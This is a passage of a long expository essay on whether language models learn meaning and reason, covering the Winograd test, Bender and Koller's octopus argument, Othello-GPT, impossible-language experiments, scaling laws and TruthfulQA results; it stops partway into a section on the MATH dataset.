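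The first jump, from almost nothing to 46 percent, involved both greater scale and a new method. GPT-2 is a transformer, a 2017 design that can draw directly on any earlier word in its context instead of relying on a running summary. It also trained on 40 gigabytes of text, far more than the 203 million words available to the LAMBADA models. Paperno and colleagues had suspected that success would require a longer-term memory and some ability to reason about its contents, and the transformer provided at least something like the memory. The later gains were much closer to pure scaling. The four versions of GPT-2 differed mainly in size. GPT-3 was "functionally similar" to GPT-2, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), but had more than a hundred times as many parameters and trained on 14 times as much text.

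LAMBADA requires a model to predict only one word, and in more than 80 percent of the passages that word has already appeared earlier in the text. An earlier system that could choose only among the words in the passage had reached 59 percent accuracy, not far behind GPT-2. Longer writing is a harder test of coherence. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented GPT-2 samples that stayed coherent for a page or more, including a news story about the discovery of talking unicorns. OpenAI had chosen the published samples by hand and said it usually took a few tries to get a good one. On topics common in the training text, such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable, but on technical subjects the model could do badly.

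GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Its summaries of news articles could get the number of cars in a crash wrong. A year later, GPT-3 produced short news articles that people had difficulty telling from human ones, though it still failed at many reasoning tasks. By then, the claim that a language model could not write a coherent paragraph was no longer plausible.

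### Amodei's explanation

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei suggested why the abilities came in this order. In his account, a tiny network learns that a sentence needs a noun and a verb but is terrible at choosing them, and a slightly larger network gets the sentences right but not the paragraphs. This follows from his speculation that the rarer patterns in the long tail of language are also more complex.

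The results fit it fairly well. The LSTMs did worst on rare constructions, and GPT-2 improved with every increase in size. Linzen and colleagues also made a rare pattern more common by training their network only on sentences with at least one noun between subject and verb. The network had fewer examples to learn from, but its error rate with one attractor still fell from 4.1 to 3.0 percent, which suggests that rarity matters.

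But size cannot be the whole explanation. Google's billion-parameter model had ample capacity to learn subject-verb agreement, yet it handled agreement worse than a smaller network did two years later. Amodei's account also conflates rarity and complexity, which the tests mostly do not separate. For example, a sentence with four attractors is both rare and hard to keep track of.

### The trophy and the suitcase

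Coherent text can still be false or absurd, as the underwater fires were. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed a test for the everyday knowledge that prevents such mistakes. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two:

The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.

The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" refers to the trophy, and in the second to the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd.

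He had good reason to think that statistics would not be enough. The two sentences are almost identical, so any clue that ignores the changed word, such as a preference for the nearest noun, gives the same answer to both and is right half the time. The answer therefore has to depend on the changed word, and the rules excluded pairs in which that word was simply associated with one of the candidates. For example, "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" was not allowed, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Answering correctly therefore seemed to require knowing that things don't fit when they are too big or the container is too small.

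The test remained hard for computers for some years. In the only contest based on it, held in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58 percent. A language model can take the test by replacing the pronoun with each candidate and comparing the probabilities. GPT-2 scored 70.7 percent this way on the standard set of 273 questions, and GPT-3 scored 88.3 percent. People score between about 92 and 97 percent in most studies.

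Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the questions broke Levesque's rules because word association could solve them. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. But these questions cannot explain the scores. Even if GPT-3 got all 37 right, it must also have got about 86 percent of the other 236 right. The same calculation gives 66 percent for GPT-2.

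Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, also tried to remove any regularities too subtle for people to notice. They paid online workers to write tens of thousands of new questions, and used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers. Then they trained 64 simple classifiers to guess the answers from those numbers, threw out questions that the classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process. One discarded question described two climbers, one on beginner walls and the other on advanced ones, and asked which was "weak". It could be answered by matching the unflattering word to the unflattering description. The 12,282 remaining questions were much harder for machines. The best model got 79.1 percent after training on about 41,000 examples, but only about 59 percent after training on 800, while people got 94 percent.

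GPT-3 scored 77.7 percent on WinoGrande, and a model trained specially for such questions passed 91 percent by 2021. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 87.5 percent when given a few examples. But by then WinoGrande was known to have faults of its own. One question stated that the tables were round and the tablecloths square, then asked which of the two were square.

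*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) quotes that question. Two of the co-authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped design the original test. The group accepted that models had beaten the test and that they had been wrong to assume this would require common sense, but they did not accept that the models had acquired common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of question without making progress on understanding.

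Levesque's test was meant to be impossible for statistical methods to pass, and they passed it, so it is easy to suspect the designers of changing the standard afterward. GPT-3 had not been trained on pronoun questions, so Hofstadter's description fits the specially trained systems better. The models may have picked up some of the relevant knowledge from text. But Kocijan and colleagues had evidence against reading too much into the scores. In several studies, models that could identify what "it" referred to often failed to pick out the correct explanation for their answer.

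## 2020 to 2026: whether models trained on text learn meaning

Once language models could write coherent paragraphs, critics had less reason to doubt that statistics could capture the form of language. The dispute moved to meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much form it sees. ("NLU" is natural language understanding.)

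Bender and Koller used "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes or sounds. They defined meaning as a relation between an expression and something outside language, which is what the speaker intends to communicate. Someone who says "Open the window!", for example, wants a window opened. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. If a language is like a table with expressions in one column and intents in the other, a model trained on text is given only the first column. Their premise is that studying one column, however thoroughly, can't reveal how it matches the other.

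### The octopus

In their main example, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but A accepts the reply "Cool idea, great job!" because A assumes it comes from someone who understood. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail here because it cannot connect the words to real things.

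The story resembles Searle's Chinese Room, but Searle assumed perfect answers, while Bender and Koller predicted that the answers would eventually go wrong. Their prediction can therefore be tested. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!", but current models give usable advice.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail because people keep finding new things to say, so it would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. They underrated generalization, since even Pereira's small model of 2000 could handle word pairs it had never seen. A model trained on the whole internet also has far more text about bears and sticks to learn from than two islanders would ever exchange, but Bender and Koller had already argued that the quantity of text was irrelevant.

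Bender and Koller were less strict about what the training data could contain. In another of their examples, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program's inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. Colleagues pointed out that the code would include unit tests, short checks that state what a piece of code should return. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them, and they counted the tests as partial grounding. This concession matters because ordinary text also contains many statements about what leads to what.

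In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose title became a slogan for the sceptical view. The paper dealt largely with the costs and harms of ever larger models. A stochastic parrot is a system that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning, which readers then supply. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) agreed that the incoherence of current models suggested they were stochastic parrots, but found no definitive reason to think that future models could not understand.

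### A theorem about assertions

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalized the point about unit tests. In its setup, a learning program can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a true answer. A language model gets less information, because real text contains errors and includes only some of these comparisons. After a finite number of queries, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which cannot make queries, must then use these representations to determine whether two expressions are equal in any context where both can occur.

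The task is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it reaches the first one with the same value, and records that string's position. Two expressions get the same number if and only if they have the same value, as "2+6" and "4+4" do.

Learning meaning from text can become impossible when the values of expressions depend on context, as they do with variables in code or pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues wrote programs that check whether a number n is smaller than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner has tried values of n up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, and the two cases differ as soon as n reaches 1,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite M fits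 all the answers so far.

The proof requires perfect answers for numbers of any size. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find the cutoff in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues said they had proved nothing about natural languages, though they expected those to be harder. The theorem's limit comes from having finitely many examples, so it would apply to a learner that could also see and act, not just to one trained on text. Someone who ran the programs and watched their output would learn only whether each n was below M, which the questions already reveal.

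### Meaning as a role among other concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) rejected the premise that meaning depends on a link to things. "Justice" refers to no obvious object, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot refer to a real one, but both have meaning. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like. A country could make stamps of clear glass or track them online, and they would still be stamps because people pay for them and attach them to letters for delivery. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery.

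Text can reveal such relations because human concepts produced it. Piantadosi and Hill compared this to inferring a theory of gravity from the moon's motion, which gravity produces. They accepted that reference is part of the meaning of some words, and that the octopus lacks something by not knowing what a coconut looks like. Bender and Koller accepted that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of meaning a system must capture to count as having meaning at all.

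Some of this can be tested by experiment, though. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that a model trained on text had recovered key parts of the geometry of colours, meaning which colours are close to which. They also cite Patel and Pavlick, who found that a few examples linking words to real colours or directions were enough for a model to match the relations it had learned to the real ones. This suggests that if the octopus already had the right relations between "rope", "coconut" and "catapult", it might need to be shown only a few objects to learn what the words refer to.

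Another reply is that meaning does require reference, but a speaker can refer to a thing without personal contact with it. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has used his name. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models*, Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model trained on a community's text may inherit the ability to refer to things in the same way. The overview also reports that researchers in the field split about evenly in a 2022 survey on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

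### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues built something close to the octopus, in a setting where they knew exactly what the messages were about. They used the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 grid. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so the disc on a square can change colour many times during a game.

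Li and colleagues wrote each Othello game as a list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The data did not describe the board, the disc colours or the rules, and it reflected which squares were neighbours only through the effect on play.

On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check for memorization, the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02 percent.

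The team then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. For each square, they trained a probe, a small separate classifier that guesses whether the square is empty, black or white. The probe's input is the network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to a prediction. The best probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time. A powerful enough probe might work out the board by itself from traces of the moves, but the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 percent of the time on an untrained network, so training had added the information.

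A network can contain information without using it, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations partway through the network's calculation. They adjusted them until the probe's output changed for one square, for example from a white disc to a black one. They repeated the edit in later layers because the network otherwise tended to restore the original disc. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

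In 1,000 such tests, the predicted moves averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board. The method worked just as well on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, averaging 0.06 errors. The network could not have memorized the right moves for those boards, so this result is strong evidence that it used an internal record of the position to choose its moves.

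Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, rather than as black and white. The first team's simplest probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had failed to find black and white discs. With the new labels, such probes were right up to 99.6 percent of the time. This weakens the objection that the probe itself computes the state of the board, since a weighted sum can compute very little. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc in the network's record of the board just by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations, with an average of 0.10 errors.

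Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves before its record of the whole board was correct. They suggested that it uses shortcuts when few empty squares are left, although editing its record of the board still changed its play. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) cites a sceptical analysis titled *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. On that reading, the network tracks the board with many separate rules that each work in some positions, rather than with anything like the rules of Othello.

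Later studies point both ways. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that their internal representations could be mapped closely onto one another, in some cases without matched examples. They took this as strong evidence that the models had learned the board, and even as an answer to the symbol grounding problem. The evidence for a shared layout is good, but similarity between models doesn't show that the layout matches the board. Larger models made fewer mistakes, and with all 20 million games nearly every move was legal, but when the models had to produce two moves in a row, between 3 and 6 percent were wrong. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) found common structure in the patterns for different squares, which would be surprising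 if the internal record of the board were only a set of unrelated detectors.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) used a harder test. A network that has learned the laws behind its data should use them when it has only a few examples of a new task. A transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted orbits well, but did not apply Newton's mechanics when the researchers adapted it to related problems. A model can evidently track the state of a system without learning its laws in a reusable form.

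Othello is also an easy case, because the rules and the board fully determine which moves are legal. Human writing has a much looser connection to the world, and writers make mistakes and lie. Even so, *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) summarizes evidence that models trained on ordinary text place cities and countries on something like a map, and historical figures along a timeline. These models still have no contact with the things their words refer to, but the evidence counts against the claim that text reveals nothing about the structure of what it describes.

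### The object on the table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a more concrete example on the Lex Fridman Podcast of what text could not teach. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves with it. LeCun said everyone knows this from experience, but he believed no text explained it, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

GPT-4 answered questions of this kind correctly the following year. The test was imperfect because OpenAI had built GPT-4 to take images as well as text, and people had by then discussed the example online. But LeCun's claim about text was doubtful from the start, because a model could learn from stories about cups on trays and luggage on carts even if nobody had written down his exact example. One right answer doesn't show a general grasp of physics. LeCun could have chosen a harder example, but he chose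 this one because it was so basic.

Training on images and actions affects Bender and Koller's argument more directly, because they limited it to systems trained on form alone. They argued that a model could not count the jumping dogs in a photograph if its training had never connected words with pictures. Developers have since trained models on images together with text. A model that writes code, runs it and learns from the result gets the inputs and outputs that were missing from the Java example. Human ratings of a chatbot's answers also carry some information about whether an answer served the user's purpose.

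New kinds of training have therefore put most current chatbots outside Bender and Koller's argument, and a defender of that argument can say that developers followed their advice. Piantadosi and Hill would say that the same change enriched meanings the models already had. They noted in 2022 that models trained on several kinds of data matched human judgements better than models trained only on text, but still could not simulate situations in which their own behaviour changes their surroundings.

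### Possible and impossible languages

In March 2023 Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in *The New York Times*. Much of it repeated Chomsky's 2011 complaint about prediction without explanation. They expected models to misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John is unwilling to talk, a mistake that current models don't make.

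In Chomsky's theory, children can acquire only certain kinds of language. The article also made the broader, testable claim that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" and learn both kinds of language equally well.

An impossible language typically has rules that count words. English turns "The dog in the corner will bark" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A rule that moved the sixth word would give the same result here but fail on most other sentences. The real rule depends on how words group into phrases, and linguists know of no human language whose grammar is based on counting. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) traces the experiments back to research in the 1990s with Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages, who was taught Berber and an invented language with impossible rules.

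Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, ran the test on the smallest version of GPT-2. They made new languages by altering every sentence in a collection of English chosen to resemble what a child hears and reads. For some languages they shuffled the words, either at random or by a fixed rule. For others they reversed all or part of the sentence, or removed the ending from a verb and put a marker four words later. "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", where S marks a singular verb. In the control for this last language, the marker came right after the verb.

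The team trained five models from scratch on each language and measured perplexity, the loss expressed as a number of equally likely choices for each token. English and the controls had the lowest perplexity, and random shuffling had the highest. The gap from the controls was much smaller for reversal and smallest for the marker languages, so the team examined the marker languages more closely. The models learned to predict the marker four words after the verb, but less reliably than in the control. Internally, all the marker models tracked singular and plural in the same way, though the control learned to do so sooner.

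Kallini and colleagues concluded that language models do not learn possible and impossible human languages equally well, as had been claimed. They suggested that GPT-2 favours languages in which words that help predict each other are close together, as they usually are in human languages. No one had programmed this preference into the model as a rule of grammar.

Critics objected to the choice of languages. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argued that randomly shuffled words have no structure at all and so are not a language, possible or impossible. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argued that the ranking of languages by how impossible they are was arbitrary, since nobody has a solid theory of what is impossible. That objection also weakens Chomsky's position, because a claim about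 impossible languages is hard to test if nobody can say which languages are impossible.

Hunter (2024) made a more precise criticism in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*. The marker test compares a marker four words away from the verb with a marker right next to it. The first might be harder because it requires counting or simply because the marker is farther away. Linguists claim that people handle distant connections well when these depend on phrases and badly when they depend on counting. A fair test would put the marker at a distance in both languages, for example after four words in one and at the end of the verb's object in the other. Hunter admitted that the second language would be hard to generate automatically.

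Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tested more languages. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on altered versions of each, which did not include the random shuffle. In most cases it learned the real and altered languages about equally well, and it sometimes did better on the altered one. Perplexity varied more between real languages than between a language and its altered versions. *Anything Goes?* (2025), which also compared languages, found some human-like preferences, but they did not fully match those of humans. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2's loss was about twice as high on reversed text as on natural text. This gap was far bigger than the one Kallini and colleagues had found, but the study used only one training run for each language.

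All these experiments used small models. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for each altered language than for its control, in percent.

| Change to English | GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
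|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| Shuffle by a fixed rule | 58.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The gap shrank as models got larger for every change except the random shuffle, which leaves no rule to learn. GPT-2 differs from the other models in more than size, because Llama and Qwen had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they saw the altered languages. Between the two Qwen models, which had the same amount of earlier training, size still had a modest effect.

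Chomsky's 2023 claim is still wrong if taken literally, since even the largest model learned English more easily than a fixed shuffle of it. But the results for larger models are closer to what he claimed. Larger models are better at learning patterns of all kinds, including many that linguists think no child could acquire. This weakens the idea that a language model resembles a child, and *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that success on even some impossible languages refutes it. In reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), whose authors include two members of Kallini's team, points out that adults in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Chomsky's claim gives little reason to expect scaling to hit a wall, however, because the ability to learn impossible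 languages does not stop a model from learning English.

### Use and understanding

Bender and Koller predicted that a system without meaning would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, but they also left room to deny understanding if a system passed. They wrote that if programs trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, this would show, surprisingly, that accurate translation does not require understanding. A critic can say the same about any task that a model learns to do. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists dismissing current systems as "stochastic parrots" among the forms of scepticism that ignore how capable they have become. A follower of Searle could agree with him about what the systems can do and still deny that they understand.

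Looking inside a model helps settle whether it understands only if people agree on what to look for. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) examines whether a system contains an internal model of its subject and principles that connect the two. For Othello-GPT, one such principle is the convention that each token stands for a particular square. Someone who thinks meaning is conceptual role can accept the network's internal board as sufficient, while someone who thinks words must be about something for the system itself can object that only the researchers know the tokens stand for squares. They could agree on every prediction, probe and edit and still disagree about whether the network understands Othello.

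## 2020 to 2022: scaling laws, and the first claim that deep learning was hitting a wall

GPT-3 was essentially a much larger GPT-2, and some people concluded from its results that size might be most of what general intelligence requires. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the more common view at first was that OpenAI had spent a lot of money on moderately better test scores.

### The scaling hypothesis

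Optimists could cite *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay published the year before GPT-3, in which Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use ever more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The chess computer that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and as computation became cheaper, methods that could use more of it took the lead.

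Sutton didn't mention language models, and his lesson is weaker than the pure scaling claim. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit, but people still have to invent the specific methods of each kind.

The writer Gwern Branwen went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to GPT-3. His strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on so much varied data. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, researchers first have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one, though each part can then be scaled up.

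Branwen's argument that better prediction should eventually require understanding depends on what is left to learn late in training. He measured loss in bits per character, where guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning words, grammar and topics brings it to about 2. The mistakes that remain are rare and subtle. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that has learned nothing about names has to guess between "he" and "she". That guess adds one bit of loss, which is only 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Keeping track of whether a person in a story is still alive reduces the average loss by even less. Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and argued that the small gap between models and people contained nearly everything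 the models still lacked, including common sense and logic.

Memorizing sums might help a network close the gap. Branwen thought a network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space needed for the general method of addition, so memorization comes first. But the internet contains far too many sums to store, and at some point the simplest way to predict them all is to learn addition.

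He had reservations about this argument. It describes what a model with a very low loss would have to be able to do, but doesn't show whether any real model could reach that loss. Reaching it might take more text than exists, impossibly large networks, or a different design. He changed his mind because he had expected returns to be shrinking by the time models reached 100 billion parameters, and at 175 billion they were not. He knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers what GPT-3 would be able to do, and he said he didn't know what a further drop in loss would bring.

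Others expected less from the same trend. A post on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that people would make wonderful things with larger models, but that these would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would produce more text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but that text would lead to little.

### Marcus's essay

The best-known attack on the scaling hypothesis came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded two AI companies. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022.

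Marcus began with reliability. He considered deep learning a pattern-recognition technique that works best when rough results are enough, such as when his phone searched for an old photo of a rabbit. Mistakes matter more in a car or a hospital, and he thought deep learning was especially bad at cases unlike its training data. For example, a Tesla driving itself had failed to recognize a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in 2016 that it would obviously outperform radiologists within five years, but Marcus wrote that it had not replaced any by 2022.

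He argued that language models had the same weakness, citing an example from tests he had done with Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd test. They gave GPT-3 a story in which you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, but you have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty. GPT-3 wrote that you drink it, then added, "You are now dead."

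Current models correctly identify grape juice as harmless. Even in 2020, GPT-3's answer was weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks, because the prompt reads like a poisoning story. Someone accidentally adds one drink to another, then tries to sniff it and can't. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and in fiction a story like that often ends badly. But this also supports Marcus's argument, since a plausible ending need not be a correct judgement about juice.

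Marcus based his first objection to scaling on that difference. Kaplan and colleagues had found that models improved smoothly at predicting words, but Marcus denied that such prediction amounted to "genuine comprehension". His second objection was that scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law, the long trend in computer chips, arguably had begun to. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he called these two points central to the earlier essay.

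Branwen would have accepted both points. He thought the lowest losses would be impossible without comprehension, not that loss was comprehension, and he had expected the trend to bend. He and Marcus disagreed about whether networks trained on text would get that far. Marcus didn't address the argument about rare and subtle errors, but he offered evidence that the returns were already shrinking. He wrote that larger models were beginning to disappoint on tests of toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, citing DeepMind's paper on Gopher and a Google paper on the chatbot model LaMDA. By his account, the LaMDA paper had found that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

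Finally, Marcus argued that deep learning needed help from symbol manipulation, the older approach in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols. If x = y + 2 and y is 12, a program can substitute 12 for y and get 14. The same rule works for any number, including those the program has never processed before. Fodor and Pylyshyn had defended symbols for a similar reason in 1988. Marcus wanted hybrids of the two approaches because he accepted that symbolic programs had done badly at recognizing images and speech.

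Marcus's main evidence that symbols still had something to offer was NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. In a 2021 competition, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by 3 to 1. Marcus suspected that this was because the game generates a new dungeon each time, so a player can't rely on memorized moves and has to understand how the objects in the game relate to each other. The result is evidence against the view that deep learning was already the best approach to everything. But it is of little use for judging scaling laws, because the losing systems were trained to play a game and nobody had shown how their performance changed with size.

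Marcus and Sutton also drew on some of the same successes. Sutton credited the computer victories at Go to search and learning. Marcus called AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a hybrid because it searches through a tree of possible moves, a symbolic method from the 1950s. Both descriptions are accurate. AlphaGo is a good counterexample to the idea that a neural network should do everything, but the tree search that engineers added is a general way of using computation, which is what Sutton had recommended.

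### Where scale helped least

In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) compared six models with between 44 million and 280 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of size, they trained all six on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text. They then tested the largest model, Gopher, on 152 tasks against whichever smaller model did best on each. Gopher's score was more than 25 percent higher on 79 tasks, up to 25 percent higher on 57, and no higher on the other 16.

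On a reading test for high-school students, accuracy rose from 31 percent for the 7.1-billion-parameter model to 72 percent for Gopher. Scores on knowledge tests also rose a lot, but scores in mathematics and logic rose much less, and Gopher did worse than a smaller model on high-school mathematics. Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

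So Marcus reported the paper correctly on reasoning. The paper supports him less on common sense, where the gains were modest largely because the smaller models had already done fairly well, though all the models remained far behind people. The results on toxicity were also mixed. Larger models responded to toxic prompts with more toxic text, but they were also better at recognizing it, and models of every size produced little of it without such prompts. The paper's main result on truthfulness went against Marcus, since Gopher gave more truthful answers than the smaller models on a test called TruthfulQA. The result closest to supporting him came from a fact-checking test, where larger models were better at separating true claims from false ones but not at separating false claims from unproven ones.

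Two features of the experiment also made scale look less useful for reasoning than it was. Gopher was trained on far too little text for its size, as Chinchilla soon showed, and this affected the smaller models in the comparison less. The researchers also tested each model with multiple-choice questions and recorded which answer it gave the highest probability, so it had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps.

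Elsewhere, Gopher exceeded expectations. In a 2021 forecasting competition, 73 people predicted the best score on the MMLU exam questions. Their average forecast for June 2022 was 57.1 percent, but Gopher reached 60.0 percent by December 2021.

### Questions that larger models got wrong

Marcus could have made a better case about truthfulness with the original results from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which he does not cite. *TruthfulQA* contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but useless, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

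Lin and colleagues expected this, because a model that gets better at predicting human text should also more reliably repeat the falsehoods that people often repeat. They called these errors imitative falsehoods, and they are a clear case where lower loss leads away from what users want.

The table gives the percentage of GPT-3's answers that were true, informative, or both. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative.

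| GPT-3 version | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |

Truthfulness fell by almost half, but the last column hardly changed after the first step. Many of the small model's true answers were irrelevant to the question. The larger models gave definite answers instead, most of which were false. The person who took the test answered 94 percent of the questions truthfully, and 87 percent of that person's answers were both true and informative.

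The way Lin and colleagues chose questions could have produced the decline by itself, because they had discarded many that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. But they found the same decline in another family of models, which they had not used to choose questions. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better.

TruthfulQA suggested that further training with a different objective would do more than size to make models truthful, and later results mostly supported this. The best of the newer models was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, though it still scored well below humans. On a multiple-choice form of the test, three newer families of models did improve with size, at least among their largest models. OpenAI had trained one of them on human preferences. Anthropic had trained another to answer as if it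 had been given a prompt asking for honesty, and without that step the model still got worse as it grew. The third, Gopher, had no such training but had learned from more carefully filtered text.

Even so, scores improved very slowly with size. Extending the line for the models trained on human preferences gave a score of only 48 percent at 10^20 parameters, hundreds of millions of times the size of GPT-3. Lin and colleagues warned against trusting a line drawn through three points, and expected faster progress in practice.

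### 10^35 parameters

Marcus gave no score or date that would show whether he was right. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) had been more precise a year earlier. It collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. One of the easier ones asks how many different groups of two marbles Tom can choose if he has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is seven, because he can take two yellow marbles or any of six pairs of different colours.

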